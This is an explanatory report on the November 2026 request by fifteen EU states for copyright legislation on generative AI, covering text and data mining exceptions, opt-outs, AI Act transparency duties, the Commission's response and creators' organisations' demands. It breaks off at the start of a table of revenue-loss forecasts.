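# Responses to the November 2026 request by fifteen EU states for copyright legislation on AI

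## What did the fifteen states ask for, and which law do they want changed?

On 20 November 2026, Germany and fourteen other EU member states asked the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to propose a law that strengthens copyright in the age of artificial intelligence. They are concerned about generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude that produce text, music, images or video on request. Developers build these systems by running software over very large collections of existing material. The Danish government, which was then chairing the member states' talks on the subject, noted in the Council of the EU's *Summary of Member States’ contributions to the Policy questionnaire* (2025) that much of this material is under copyright. Many authors, musicians and publishers object that developers use their work without asking or paying. The technology industry replies that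 EU law already allows much of this use.

The fifteen states want changes mainly to Directive (EU) 2019/790 on copyright in the Digital Single Market (the 2019 Copyright Directive). A directive is an EU law that each member state has to write into its own national law. The EU adopted this one more than three years before ChatGPT appeared.

### The signatories

The request became public on 17 November, when Euronews' *‘Time for action’* (2026) reported that Germany and ten other countries were urging the Commission to legislate. Four more states had joined by the time the EU's culture ministers met in Brussels three days later, when *15 EU-Staaten wollen Urheberrecht an KI-Zeitalter anpassen* (2026) reported the total as Germany and fourteen others.

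Press coverage identifies six of the fifteen states. Schlinger (2026), in *GESAC und Holzmüller werten EU-Rats-Vorstoß als „wichtiges Signal“ in Sachen KI-Regulierung*, lists Germany, Austria, France, the Netherlands and Spain, and Hesse (2026), in *KI und Urheberrecht*, adds Poland. Neither names the other nine. Romania spoke in favour of the German initiative at the meeting, according to the Romanian culture ministry's *Comunicat de presă* (Ministerul Culturii, 2026). Its delegation wanted real transparency about the protected works used in training and a fair balance between protecting creators and supporting innovation, but the ministry does not say that Romania signed the request. We also can't tell who signed in November from the names on an earlier eight-state note, the Council of the EU's *On the necessity of assessing the EU copyright legal framework* (2026).

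Reports give different numbers of states. The headline of the German government's press release, to which Hesse links, refers to fourteen EU states joining a German initiative, which makes fifteen with Germany. The count on 17 November was eleven. Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026), a 3 December report on a German-led call to make AI companies pay creators, gives thirteen.

### The demands

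Wolfram Weimer, Germany's minister of state for culture and media, pushed the initiative at the meeting under the slogan "time for action". Most public information about its content comes from him and his office. Schlinger quotes Weimer's office as saying that the fifteen want a legislative proposal "as soon as possible" to create a better copyright environment for creativity and innovation in Europe. Hesse reports four more specific wishes: payment, transparency, enforcement and continued lawful access for AI companies.

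Weimer consistently put payment first. "Creative diversity must not be a free raw material for the AI industry," he said, and anyone who uses creative work has to respect it and so pay for it appropriately. He named no sum or method of calculation, and there are at least two different ways to get money from an AI company to an author. One is a licence, where the company needs permission, the author or publisher can refuse it, and the price is negotiated. The other is a statutory remuneration right, where the law grants a claim to payment whether or not anyone has agreed to the use. An author with a statutory right but no power to refuse may be paid more reliably, but cannot keep a book out of a training set. Weimer's public statements on 20 November fit either model. Germany put forward its own version a week later.

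The demand for transparency concerns training data. A publisher that does not know which of its books a developer used cannot ask a sensible price for them and has little chance of winning a lawsuit. The states also make the related demand for better ways to enforce existing rights. In doing so, they assume that present law already forbids some of what AI developers do. It does, although how much it forbids is in dispute.

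The fifteen states also want AI companies to remain able to use protected content lawfully, so they are not asking for a ban on training with copyrighted works. They leave open whether access should stay free unless rights holders object, or require a licence from the start. This is probably the largest single question for both creators and AI companies, and the states could agree on all four wishes without answering it.

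Weimer also asked for "fair competitive conditions". He may have meant competition between human creators and machines, or between AI companies that pay for content and those that do not.

None of the reported requests includes an article number. The culture ministers' debate in May 2026 was more precise. According to Agence Europe's *Eight EU countries in favour of fair remuneration for AI*, the ministers discussed whether the 2019 Copyright Directive still suited AI, and Spain's culture minister, Ernest Urtasun, wanted to clarify the scope of the provision that permits the copying of protected works under certain conditions. GESAC, the umbrella organisation of European authors' societies, identified that provision as Article 4.

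### Why training touches copyright

Copyright lets authors control the copying of their books, but not who reads them. An EU directive from 2001, still in force, gives authors the exclusive right to authorise or prohibit the reproduction of their works, in whole or in part, permanently or temporarily. A person can read a borrowed novel without copying it, but a computer has to make several copies to process the same novel.

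A crawler, a program that moves from one web page to another and saves what it finds, usually makes the first copy when it downloads a file to the developer's servers. In *KI-Training, Chatbots und Web-Crawling*, the lawyer Solmecke (2026) describes crawlers copying articles and reportage into training databases without asking permission. The developer then cleans the text, removes duplicates and cuts it into short units, which makes more copies. During training, computers load those units into memory while they adjust the model's numerical settings until it predicts text well. Whether the finished model also contains copies of the works is a separate dispute, which matters most where a system can reproduce long passages word for word.

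The developer needs permission for each of these copies unless an exception makes the copying lawful without it. The relevant exceptions are those for text and data mining in Articles 3 and 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive. The directive defines text and data mining broadly, as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, including patterns, trends and correlations.

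### Articles 3 and 4, and the opt-out

Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as universities, libraries and museums, copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them and the purpose is scientific research. Authors and publishers cannot object, and a contract term that forbids such mining has no effect. The institution may keep its copies, with appropriate security, for as long as the research requires, for example so that others can verify the results.

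Article 4 is the one over which AI companies and rights holders quarrel. Anyone may rely on it, for any purpose, including a commercial one. There are three conditions:

- The work must be lawfully accessible. A subscription counts, and so does a page that the publisher has put on the open web.
- The copies may exist only for as long as the mining requires.
- The rights holder must not have reserved this use.

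Article 4 provides no payment for the author.

The third condition is that the rights holder has not opted out. Rights holders must opt out expressly and "in an appropriate manner", which for works on the public internet means in machine-readable form. The preamble to the directive mentions metadata (descriptive information inside or alongside a file) and a website's terms and conditions. Many sites use robots.txt, a text file in which the owner lists the parts of the site that crawlers should not visit. The Commission's voluntary code of practice for AI providers, published in 2025, commits signatories to having their crawlers read and follow these files.

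Reserving rights is difficult when a work exists in several places. A robots.txt file applies to one website, and the author does not control the files of a bookshop, library platform or fan's blog that also holds the text. The directive sets no binding technical standard, and it leaves room for argument about who should make the reservation when the author, the publisher and a distributor each hold some of the rights. The basic difficulty is that Article 4 requires the rights holder to object, in a form that somebody else's software will recognise, whereas ordinarily the person who wants to copy a work has to ask permission.

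*Update on AI & Copyright* (2026), from the German digital industry association Bitkom, describes the arrangement as an appropriate balance that permits innovative uses of publicly accessible content and lets rights holders reserve their rights. That is a fair description of the legal text, but a less convincing one of how it works for an individual author, who has no crawler logs and no standard form to fill in.

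A more basic disagreement is whether training a generative model is text and data mining at all. The broad definition favours the AI companies, because a training run is an automated analysis that extracts patterns and correlations. They can also point to the AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on artificial intelligence, which requires model providers to respect opt-outs under Article 4. That requirement would make little sense if Article 4 did not apply to training.

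On the other side, the legislators of 2019 had in mind analysis that produces information about works, whereas a generative system produces new texts and songs that may compete with the works themselves. Exceptions must also pass the three-step test in EU law. They may apply only in certain special cases, may not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and may not unreasonably prejudice the rights holder's legitimate interests. If machine-made novels replace human-written ones in the shops, the second and third steps become hard to pass.

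The European Parliament faced this problem when preparing its own resolution, adopted in March 2026. Voss (2025), the draft report that began the work, listed the status of this "new kind of use" among the key legal questions. Wording in the amendment papers, European Parliament (2026), described the training of generative AI as "currently not covered" and called for rules that expressly included it and provided a standardised machine-readable opt-out. This leaves politicians who want to protect authors in a slightly awkward position, because they need a new law to get anyone paid if Article 4 covers training, but if it doesn't, developers already need permission and the law mainly needs enforcing.

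### One e-book, with and without an opt-out

Suppose a publisher promotes a novelist's e-book by offering it as a free download for a week. During that week, an AI developer's crawler copies the file to a server in Frankfurt.

If the publisher has made no reservation, and Article 4 does cover training, the developer may use the file because it was lawfully accessible. That includes copying it, converting it to plain text, cutting it up, training a model on it, and keeping the copies while that work goes on. The developer does not have to pay the novelist or tell her. She also has no claim under Article 4 if a customer later asks the finished system for a novel in her style. But if the answer contained a long passage of her actual text, that passage might be a new and unlawful copy.

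If the publisher had put a machine-readable reservation on the download page and in the file, the developer could not rely on Article 4 and would have to leave the book out or buy a licence. If it trained on the book anyway, it would infringe copyright, and the rights holder could sue.

Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* that whoever sues has to prove that the work was in the training data, which usually succeeds only if the work is recognisable in the system's output. A model can learn a good deal from a novel without reproducing a page of it. The novelist may therefore have a valid opt-out that a developer ignored and still lose for lack of evidence. This practical difficulty of proof is behind the fifteen states' wishes for transparency and enforcement.

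Small changes in the facts alter the result. If the file came from a pirate site, the developer has a serious problem even without an opt-out, because Article 4 requires lawful access. If a university copied the book for scientific research, Article 3 applies and the reservation has no effect. If the publisher adds its reservation only after the training run, nothing in the directive requires the developer to remove the book's influence from the model. If the server is in Virginia instead of Frankfurt, American law governs the copying, because copyright is territorial and each country's law governs acts on its own territory. A stricter Article 4 would therefore not, by itself, reach a developer who does all the copying abroad. Bitkom insists that any new measure respect the principle of territoriality.

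### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act regulates AI models as products. It applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, the versatile models behind chatbots and many other applications, when they place those models on the EU market. Since August 2025, these providers have had two copyright duties.

The first is to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including identifying and respecting opt-outs under Article 4. According to the act's preamble, this should apply wherever the training takes place, so that no one gains an advantage by training under laxer rules abroad. But a preamble guides interpretation and does not create a duty by itself, and a product safety law may not be able to extend EU copyright law to training abroad. Companies and rights holders still disagree about this.

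The second duty is to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, using a template from the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. The provider names the large datasets it used and describes its other sources in general terms, but does not have to list the works. For material from the web, it lists the most important domain names, broadly the top tenth by volume of content.

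The novelist could therefore learn from the summary that the developer's crawler had visited her publisher's website, if the site was large enough to be listed, but not whether it had taken her book. The summary would give her a reason to ask questions and perhaps a first piece of evidence. The AI Act does not entitle her to payment or change the burden of proof in a copyright case.

### The press publishers' right

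Article 15 of the 2019 Copyright Directive gives news publishers a right in their publications that is separate from the journalists' copyright in the articles. Lawyers call this a related or neighbouring right, and it appears as "the new related right for press publishers" in a Danish presidency questionnaire to the member states (Council of the EU, 2025). An online service needs the publisher's permission to reproduce a press publication or make it available to the public. The right lasts two years from the first of January after publication, and the journalists are to receive an appropriate share of what the publisher earns from it.

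It does not cover hyperlinks, single words or "very short extracts", a phrase the directive does not define. In 2019 the typical case was a search engine or news aggregator that showed a headline and two lines of text under a link. The rule is a poor fit for a chatbot that answers a question by summarising three newspaper articles in its own words, since the chatbot may satisfy the reader without showing any extract.

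Article 15 gives publishers less protection against AI training than one might expect, because the exceptions in Articles 3 and 4 also apply to the press publishers' right. A newspaper that has not opted out is therefore in much the same position as the novelist, and one that has opted out faces the same problem of proof. News Media Europe's *Contribution to the Call for Evidence on Copyright* (2026) sets out the publishers' view that copyright and neighbouring rights are the most important safeguards for investment in journalism, and that the present framework is robust but lacks the guardrails and enforcement that AI makes necessary.

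### What a request can set in motion

The fifteen states are a majority of the EU's twenty-seven members, but they cannot introduce a copyright bill themselves. Under Article 17 of the Treaty on European Union, only the Commission can propose legislation, apart from a few special cases that do not include copyright. The member states' ministers, meeting as the Council, and the European Parliament can amend, pass or reject the Commission's proposals.

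Under the EU treaties, the Council can formally request that the Commission submit a proposal if a simple majority of fourteen states agrees. The Commission may decline but must give its reasons. Fifteen states would have had the votes for this, but Germany instead raised the subject under "any other business", as Ministerul Culturii reports. In that part of the agenda, ministers inform one another and exchange views without taking a decision. The November request is therefore a statement by fifteen governments rather than a request from the Council as an institution.

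The request places no obligation or deadline on the Commission. It can put political pressure on the Commission, which was already planning a directive in this field, and give it some idea of how many governments would welcome a stricter text. As Hesse points out, AI companies have no new duties until the Commission makes a proposal and it completes the EU's legislative procedure.

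## How did the European Commission respond?

It is unclear what the Commission told the ministers on 20 November. Schlinger's account quotes Weimer and two creators' organisations, but nobody from the Commission. A commissioner may well have answered, since the Commission attends Council meetings and often responds to points under "any other business". But the commissioner who normally attends culture ministers' meetings is responsible for culture, while the Commission's digital department handles copyright. A firm promise of a new law would have needed that department's agreement.

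The Commission had already told the European Parliament in April 2026 that it was reviewing EU copyright legislation and would start a public consultation in the summer, according to a Council of the EU note of 8 May. The consultation opened in late September, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026), and closed on 3 November, seventeen days before the ministers met. The Commission is unlikely to have finished reading the replies by then, which would be a good reason not to promise particular rules.

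The full title of the European Commission's questionnaire, *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment*, ends with "for European creativity and innovation". Weimer's office described the aim of the November request in almost the same words. The fifteen states had apparently borrowed the Commission's working title and were urging the Commission to finish a project it had begun. The Commission's language was more tentative. It wrote of a "potential initiative" in the questionnaire's title and of "possible future measures" in its announcement of the consultation, *La Commission sollicite un retour d'information sur les défis*.

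Culture ministers had made a similar appeal in the spring. According to *AI and Copyright* (Szczepanski, 2026), several of them spent nearly an hour on 12 May asking the Commission to reopen the copyright debate thoroughly. They were discussing a resolution that the European Parliament had adopted two months earlier. The Commission's written reply to that resolution shows in some detail where it stood before the November request.

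### The Parliament's resolution

The European Parliament adopted the resolution *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* on 10 March 2026 with 460 votes in favour. The resolution called current copyright law "insufficient to address the challenge of licensing copyrighted material" for generative AI, and asked for an additional legal framework. MEPs wanted AI providers to disclose which protected works they use, and courts to presume use if a provider does not disclose this. They also wanted a working market for licences, some form of payment for past use, and control for news publishers over what AI systems do with their articles.

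The MEPs' most far-reaching demand was that EU copyright law apply to every generative model offered in the EU, wherever the developer trained it, and that the EU bar models that do not comply. The developer who copied the novelist's e-book could then not avoid EU copyright law by using a server in Virginia instead of one in Frankfurt. This would be a large change to the principle of territoriality, on which international copyright rests, and the MEPs conceded in their preamble that the EU could adapt that principle only as far as EU and international law permit.

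They were less decided about how to achieve this. They called for a new legal framework in one paragraph and told the Commission to propose a presumption of use in another. In a third, they asked for an urgent assessment of whether existing law is adequate for AI training, "without presupposing the need for legislative revision". These passages are hard to reconcile, and the Commission could choose the one it preferred.

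The Parliament also chose a fairly weak instrument, an ordinary own-initiative resolution. Under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a majority of all MEPs, at present 361 of 720, can formally request a legislative proposal, and the Commission must give reasons if it does not make one. The resolution's 460 votes would have been enough for such a request, but its text did not include one. It therefore put the Commission under much the same kind of pressure as the fifteen states did in November.

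### The Commission's general answer

The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* has a July 2026 date in its file name, but parts of it must have been written earlier because they refer to early June 2026 as in the future. The Commission welcomed the resolution and said it "fully shares" the aim of keeping copyright law relevant as generative AI develops. It summarised but did not endorse the MEPs' finding that the law is insufficient, and described the 2019 Copyright Directive as a balanced approach that protects creators and encourages investment.

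The Commission did agree to examine whether the text and data mining exceptions still suit present conditions. It would also "explore the need for adjustments" to copyright law, or for additional measures. This was a limited concession, because Article 30 of the 2019 Copyright Directive already obliges the Commission to review the directive at some point after 7 June 2026. The MEPs had asked for a quick assessment before that review and independent of it, but the Commission offered only the review.

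The Commission leaned towards the view that Article 4 covers AI training, which is disputed. It repeated the AI Act's preamble, under which providers of general-purpose models need authorisation to mine works whose rights holders have opted out. This helps publishers with a valid opt-out, but it also implies that developers may use other publishers' works for free, so those publishers cannot sell them a licence. The Commission went no further and left the interpretation of Article 4 to the EU's Court of Justice.

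In its follow-up, the Commission neither promised to propose a law nor rejected any of the main demands outright. Where it disagreed or was undecided, it tended to answer a related question or none. It did not mention the demand on territory, which is a substantial gap because a stricter rule for training inside the EU gives developers a reason to train outside it.

### Transparency and the presumption of use

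MEPs and the Commission differ most clearly over how much an AI provider has to disclose. In the preamble to its resolution, the European Parliament asked for an itemised list of each protected work used in training. It wanted similar disclosure of works that a finished system retrieves to answer users, since a developer may copy an article for that purpose long after training. Crawlers would have to identify themselves to the websites they visit, and AI companies would have to keep detailed records of what they crawl. Providers would report to a trusted intermediary, and MEPs suggested the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), which registers EU trade marks and designs, for this role.

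The European Commission defended the summary template it had published in July 2025. The template requires providers to list the main web domains but not individual works. Small and medium-sized companies have to list only the top 5 per cent of domains or 1,000, whichever is lower. Providers must also name their crawlers and give the period in which they collected material, so an author may at least learn when a crawler visited her publisher's website.

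The Commission justifies stopping there by arguing that disclosure must take account of trade secrets. AI companies regard the choice and mixture of training data as part of what makes one model better than another. The MEPs accepted that trade secrets deserve protection, but maintained in their preamble that merely naming the third-party works used does not reveal one. That is a fair point about a single title, but a competitor would learn rather more from a complete list of millions. The two institutions never really addressed each other's version of the problem.

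The Commission recommends that providers answer rights holders' requests for more information about the use of works from particular web domains. The novelist's publisher could ask the developer about the publisher's own site, but the developer could ignore the request because the recommendation is voluntary. The Commission also promised to explore "complementary mechanisms" to help rights holders get the information they need for licensing and lawsuits. It pointed out that the AI Office would have effective enforcement powers from August 2026 and would check the summaries against the template. Those checks may improve poor summaries, but they cannot make a provider disclose information the template does not cover.

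The MEPs' proposed presumption of use would address the same problem by shifting the burden of proof to the provider. If a provider had not fully met its transparency duties, a court would assume that it had used the protected works in question unless the provider proved otherwise. If the rights holder won, the provider would also pay their reasonable legal costs. The novelist whose opt-out a developer ignored would no longer have to find her own sentences in a chatbot's answers to have a viable case.

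A provider that disclosed everything would escape the presumption, so the rule would work largely as an incentive to disclose. Its effect depends on how much the law requires providers to disclose. The rule would be severe if providers had to supply an itemised list. If it applied only to providers that had not filled in the present template, most large companies could avoid it with a few days' work, and authors would be little better off.

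The Commission cited the paragraph containing this demand in the heading of its passage on transparency but did not discuss it there. Elsewhere it undertook to "investigate measures to strengthen the enforcement position of rightsholders" against misuse of their works in training. A presumption could be one such measure, so the Commission had neither accepted nor refused it by the summer of 2026, although the MEPs had asked for a proposal rather than an investigation.

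### Opt-outs

The Commission had most to report about opt-outs, where it could continue existing work without changing the law. It was already bringing rights holders and AI companies together to agree on which machine-readable signals crawlers should recognise. Companies that have signed its code of practice must also follow future versions of robots.txt if the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, shows that they are workable.

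A more ambitious idea was a registry of opt-outs. The European Commission was finishing a study of whether such a registry could use content-based digital fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from the content of a work, such as the sound of a recording. It stays much the same when somebody changes the file's name or format. A developer could calculate the fingerprints of the files it had collected, compare them with the registry and remove the matches. The opt-out would then cover copies on other websites, which the publisher's robots.txt cannot do.

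Such a registry could not be compulsory for authors, because the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, forbids countries to require formalities such as registration before authors can hold or exercise copyright. The Commission therefore called the registry a "complementary" way to opt out and referred to the convention. MEPs had proposed a similar registry, which EUIPO would run and which would leave earlier opt-outs valid. The Commission did not say who would run its version.

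A registry is the part of the follow-up closest to what the Parliament wanted, and it would be useful. But authors would still have to object, and they could not tell from the registry whether a developer had consulted it. An author who is content for machines to read her work but wants to be paid would gain only if the developer responded to her objection by offering a licence.

### Licences and payment

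The Commission agreed to explore new measures to help rights holders and AI companies reach licensing agreements. It said rights holders should be able to earn from these agreements in a way that respects the work, "including its market value", while AI providers should get legitimate access to high-quality content. The wording suggests the Commission was thinking of negotiated prices. It did not endorse a statutory remuneration right.

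The European Parliament also preferred licences. It wanted the Commission to help set up voluntary collective agreements for each sector, so that an AI company could deal with one organisation for many authors, and it insisted that an author's refusal be respected. It opposed giving AI providers a global licence to train in return for a flat-rate payment. Under such a licence, the owners of a specialist reference work and a hastily written web page would be paid on much the same basis, and neither could refuse.

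Past use is harder to address because it is too late to negotiate a licence beforehand. MEPs asked the Commission to examine requiring providers of general-purpose models to make immediate, fair and proportionate payment where no licensing market had yet developed. The obligation would last until the wider reforms were in place. With this request, the Parliament came close to proposing a temporary statutory payment. It added in its preamble that a company should not treat a new licence as making up for its earlier unauthorised use.

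The Commission again cited the relevant paragraph and did not answer it. Paying for past uses would be difficult. Somebody would have to decide which uses were unlawful, and if Article 4 does cover training, many uses of works without an opt-out were lawful at the time. Paying for those would need a justification other than compensation for infringement. Somebody would also have to divide the money without knowing which works each company had used. The Commission discussed none of these difficulties, so its reply gives creators who hope to be paid for models already on the market nothing to rely on.

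### News media and the case before the Court

MEPs made their strongest demands on behalf of the press. They wanted publishers and journalists to control the use of their content in training, and they wanted to require AI companies to get express consent for uses beyond training. The most important such use is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a chatbot looks up documents when a user asks a question and uses them to write its answer. MEPs also asked the Commission to assess a scheme that would require AI providers to pay news outlets from which they demonstrably divert readers and revenue, with particular attention to local and regional media.

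The European Commission was more willing to accept the problem than the proposed remedies. It promised to evaluate whether current law can mitigate the "adverse substitutive effects" of retrieval-augmented generation, meaning the harm done when people read a chatbot's answer instead of the newspaper, and whether the press publishers' right has helped publishers license their content and get paid. It did not respond to the demand for express consent or to the compensation scheme. It pointed to the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for the largest online platforms, which forbids those platforms from ranking their own services, including AI services, above similar ones from other companies. That rule may affect where a link appears on a page, but it does not entitle a newspaper to payment when a chatbot summarises its article.

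For the legal questions about news and training, the Commission referred to case C-250/25, in which the Hungarian company Like Company is suing Google over answers from the Gemini chatbot. *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2026) describes it as the first case on generative AI and copyright to reach the Court of Justice. In its follow-up, the Commission expected the judges to rule on the meaning of Article 4. Waiting for the judgment seemed reasonable, since a law drafted earlier might have had to change afterwards.

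That expectation has looked less secure since 3 November, when Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General advising the Court on the case, delivered his opinion. Szpunar (2026) concludes in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that the questions about training are hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. The Court often follows its Advocates General but does not have to. If it follows Szpunar, it can decide the case without settling whether Article 4 covers AI training.

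Szpunar still addressed the point, concluding that the three-step test does not require interpreting the mining exception in Article 4 differently from how its wording, context and purpose suggest. Because the test can only narrow an exception, he presumably reads Article 4 as covering training. He was more favourable to publishers on news, treating retrieval-augmented generation as an online use of a press publication, to which Article 15 can apply. Whether a particular answer infringes the Article 15 right depends on further circumstances.

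The Commission may therefore get guidance on chatbots and news but no binding guidance on training, which is the larger issue for novelists, composers and illustrators. If so, it would have one less reason to wait, and the fifteen governments would have a stronger case for asking it to hurry.

### Had "Brussels" already called for payment?

Satellifacts, drawing on the news agency AFP, reported on 3 December that thirteen countries wanted to require AI companies to pay creators, "as Brussels has already called for". This seems to put the Commission's position much closer to that of the states. It is unclear who made that earlier call, or when.

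If "Brussels" means the Commission, the phrase goes well beyond the follow-up, in which the Commission promised only to explore ways to make licensing easier. It seems unlikely that a commissioner had gone further in a speech or interview. On the same day, Teraz.sk's *Trinásť krajín EÚ navrhuje, aby firmy vyvíjajúce AI platili umelcov* (2026) reported that the countries had asked the Commission to consider a statutory right to remuneration, which they would hardly have needed to do if the Commission were already demanding one. Journalists also use "Brussels" for the EU institutions in general. The Parliament's March resolution fits the phrase much better and is the more likely source, though AFP may have meant something else.

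### How close is the Commission to the fifteen states?

The Commission's plans and the fifteen states' request cover similar subjects. The Commission had already committed to examining payment, transparency and enforcement before the states made their request, and its phrase "legitimate access to high-quality content" for AI providers is very close to their wish for continued lawful access. The two sides do not openly disagree on payment, partly because the November request, as reported, does not specify whether it should come through licences or a statutory right. The Commission prefers licences, which could cause disagreement once governments ask for something more specific.

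The Commission and the fifteen governments are further apart on whether the EU needs a new law. The governments have concluded that it does. In its July follow-up and September consultation, the Commission still treated that as a question to investigate, and it largely defended the existing rules on transparency.

The states and the Commission also differ considerably on timing. The states want a proposal "as soon as possible". The Commission gave no date for one in its follow-up, and the consultation it had announced for the summer began on 29 September. Its undertaking to "explore the need" for measures could lead to either a bill within months or a report that finds no need for one.

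## How did authors, musicians and other creators' organisations respond?

All the creators' organisations known to have commented on the November request welcomed it. According to Schlinger, GESAC called it "a strong signal" and saw growing recognition that authors need legislation to protect their rights and pay. Tobias Holzmüller, chief executive of GEMA, the German collecting society for composers, lyricists and music publishers, called it a major step and thanked Weimer for leading the effort. He wrote that Europe was finally making progress with laws against the "theft" of protected content by AI.

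The third direct reaction came from AEPO-ARTIS, which represents European performers' collecting societies. It counted fourteen states and described their aims as fair remuneration, transparency about training data and "effective enforcement of rights reservations". Rights reservations are opt-outs. If that description is accurate, the governments' aim on enforcement is fairly modest, because they take for granted an opt-out system that many creators want abolished.

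No direct reaction is known from organisations of writers, translators, screenwriters or visual artists, or from record labels and film producers. They may well have commented somewhere easy to miss, such as LinkedIn, where GESAC and Holzmüller both responded.

To learn what creators want a new law to contain, we have to rely on responses to the Commission's June 2026 call for evidence. Creators' groups wrote these standing positions five months before the fifteen states made their request. The call drew 432 responses, according to the *Report on the review of the 2019 EU rules on copyright* (2026) by Initiative Urheberrecht, an alliance of 44 German organisations of authors and performers.

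### Permission before use

Creators' groups broadly agree that AI companies should ask before copying a work, but they disagree on how to change the law to require this. In *8 Demands for a sustainable future of Authors’ Right* (2026), the European Writers' Council, a federation of 55 authors' organisations in the book sector, called on the EU to remove the text and data mining exceptions. It made the same demand to the European Parliament's culture committee in September, according to Creatives Unite's *Europe's Authors Call For A Change in Europe’s Mindset Regarding AI*. Taken literally, this would also affect companies that have nothing to do with generative AI, such as one that scans news reports for signs of a disease outbreak.

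The Society of Audiovisual Authors (SAA), which represents screenwriters, directors and their collecting societies, wants to keep the exceptions but have the law confirm that they do not cover generative AI. In its *EU Commission call for evidence on EU copyright rules* (2026), SAA also asks for "an absolute fence" between the exception for research (Article 3) and the one for everyone else (Article 4).

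The fence is a response to a German lawsuit, which Initiative Urheberrecht's *Call for Evidence on EU Copyright Rules* (2026) describes. The photographer Robert Kneschke had published a picture through a stock agency whose terms of use prohibited automated downloading. LAION, a non-profit association, downloaded it anyway for a dataset of 5.85 billion image-caption pairs, which commercial developers later used to train image generators. A Hamburg court dismissed Kneschke's claim in 2024 because it regarded LAION as a research organisation, against which an opt-out has no effect.

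The appeal court agreed in December 2025 and added that Article 4 covered the copying. It expressly extended that article to the training of generative AI, and held the agency's opt-out invalid because a sentence in ordinary language was not machine-readable by 2021 standards. Kneschke appealed again, and the Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing for September 2026. Initiative Urheberrecht fears that companies will have non-profit bodies collect their training data. This worry is reasonable if the Hamburg reasoning stands, though Article 4 would then often let the companies collect the data themselves.

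Many creators cannot opt out at all. AEPO-ARTIS points out that performers and authors often have no access to the website or file where a machine-readable opt-out would have to be placed. Translators, for example, depend on their publishers to add one. German film authors are even worse off because national law makes them transfer their rights to the producer. Some collecting societies have tried to opt out on behalf of all their members. ADAMI and SPEDIDAM in France did so in March 2025 and were, according to AEPO-ARTIS, the first performers' societies anywhere to use the opt-out. Since the Hamburg judgment, it is uncertain whether such a declaration would be valid if crawlers cannot read it.

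This explains why some of these organisations criticised one of the Commission's more concrete ideas, a registry of opt-outs. GESAC (2026) warned that a central registry would add complexity without solving the core problem. IMPF (2026), the body for independent music publishers, asked the Commission to reject opt-out registries altogether. CEPIC (2026), the association of picture agencies, instead asked for more effective opt-outs. An agency runs its own website and controls its own files, so it can use opt-outs more effectively than a session musician can.

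GESAC's first priority is a rule that EU copyright law applies to every generative AI service available in the EU, wherever the training took place. The Commission has taken a step towards this, but it helps only rights holders who managed to opt out. AEPO-ARTIS reported that commissioner Henna Virkkunen told the Parliament in February 2026 that providers have to respect EU opt-outs wherever they train.

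### Disclosure of the works used

The organisations consider the Commission's template for training data summaries close to useless, because it does not require developers to name individual works. The European Writers' Council wants developers to document, title by title, which books they used, where they got them and what they did with them. It wants this requirement to apply to non-commercial developers too, which would cover an association like LAION.

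Initiative Urheberrecht wants developers to be required to give this information directly to rights holders and their collecting societies, in enough detail to identify both the web domain and the title. SAA suggests that companies share the data under non-disclosure agreements. This is probably the best answer so far to the argument about trade secrets, because a collecting society could check a developer's list against its own catalogue without any competitor seeing the list. But an author who doesn't belong to a society would have to rely on someone else to check the list for their work.

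GESAC would have AI companies either take a licence or supply detailed, verifiable information to show that they did not use the works. IMPF goes further and wants transparency to be a condition of access to the EU market.

### How a presumption of use would work

A novelist whose opt-out a developer ignored currently has to prove that her book was in the training data. GEMA has shown that such proof is possible when a system repeats a work. It sued OpenAI over song lyrics, and in November 2025 a Munich court found that the models had stored the lyrics almost in full and that the mining exception does not cover such memorisation. In a second case, GEMA typed lyrics and a genre into the music generator Suno and got back recordings nearly indistinguishable from the originals. Suno's operators disagree with the Munich judgment in that case and were considering an appeal, according to Schwarzkopp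 (2026), in *Bundesregierung will Suno & Co für generierte Musik zur Kasse bitten*.

Song lyrics are short and fans copy them all over the web, so a model is likely to memorise them. It won't memorise a novel that sold two thousand copies in the same way, so the novelist lacks that evidence that the book was used. A presumption of use would let the novelist prove some simpler fact rather than the use itself. The developer could still rebut the presumption, for example by producing records showing that neither the title nor the text appears in them. A developer that had kept no records would lose on this point, so developers would have a good reason to keep them.

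The proposals differ on when the presumption would apply. Under the Parliament's version, it would apply when a provider fails to meet its transparency duties. IMPF would apply it when a company refuses to be transparent or to discuss a licence. Initiative Urheberrecht would require the rights holder or a collecting society to present "a reasonable basis" for the claim. A summary showing that the developer's crawler had visited the publisher's website might be enough.

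GESAC's version gives collecting societies the most leverage. The presumption would apply automatically when a service refuses to cooperate in good faith with authors' societies and "main rightholders", or fails to disclose its sources in detail. An AI company would therefore weaken its position in court by ignoring GEMA's letters, but perhaps not by ignoring the novelist's, because she is unlikely to count as a main rightholder.

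GESAC also wants the presumption to cover stages after the original training, including fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of material) and retrieval-augmented generation. A company whose records show no protected works in the original training could still have used them in these later stages.

Even if the court presumes that the developer used the book, the developer can still deny infringement by arguing that it had a licence, or that Article 4 allowed the copying because nobody had opted out. Connect Europe, the telecoms industry association, argues in its consultation response (2026) that training does not always involve protected works, and that a provider that used them may have had permission. The presumption would therefore help the novelist a great deal if she had a valid opt-out. If she had none, and Article 4 covers training, the presumed use would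 be lawful.

### How much income is at stake?

Creators' groups also want payment because AI output competes with creators' work, whether or not it resembles any particular song or book. To support this, GESAC cites several forecasts, all commissioned or published by collecting societies or their international confederation, CISAC.

| Forecast by | Commissioned or published by | Creators | Possible loss of revenue |
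|---|---|---|---|
| Goldmedia | GEMA and SACEM | Music, Germany and France | 27% by 2028 |
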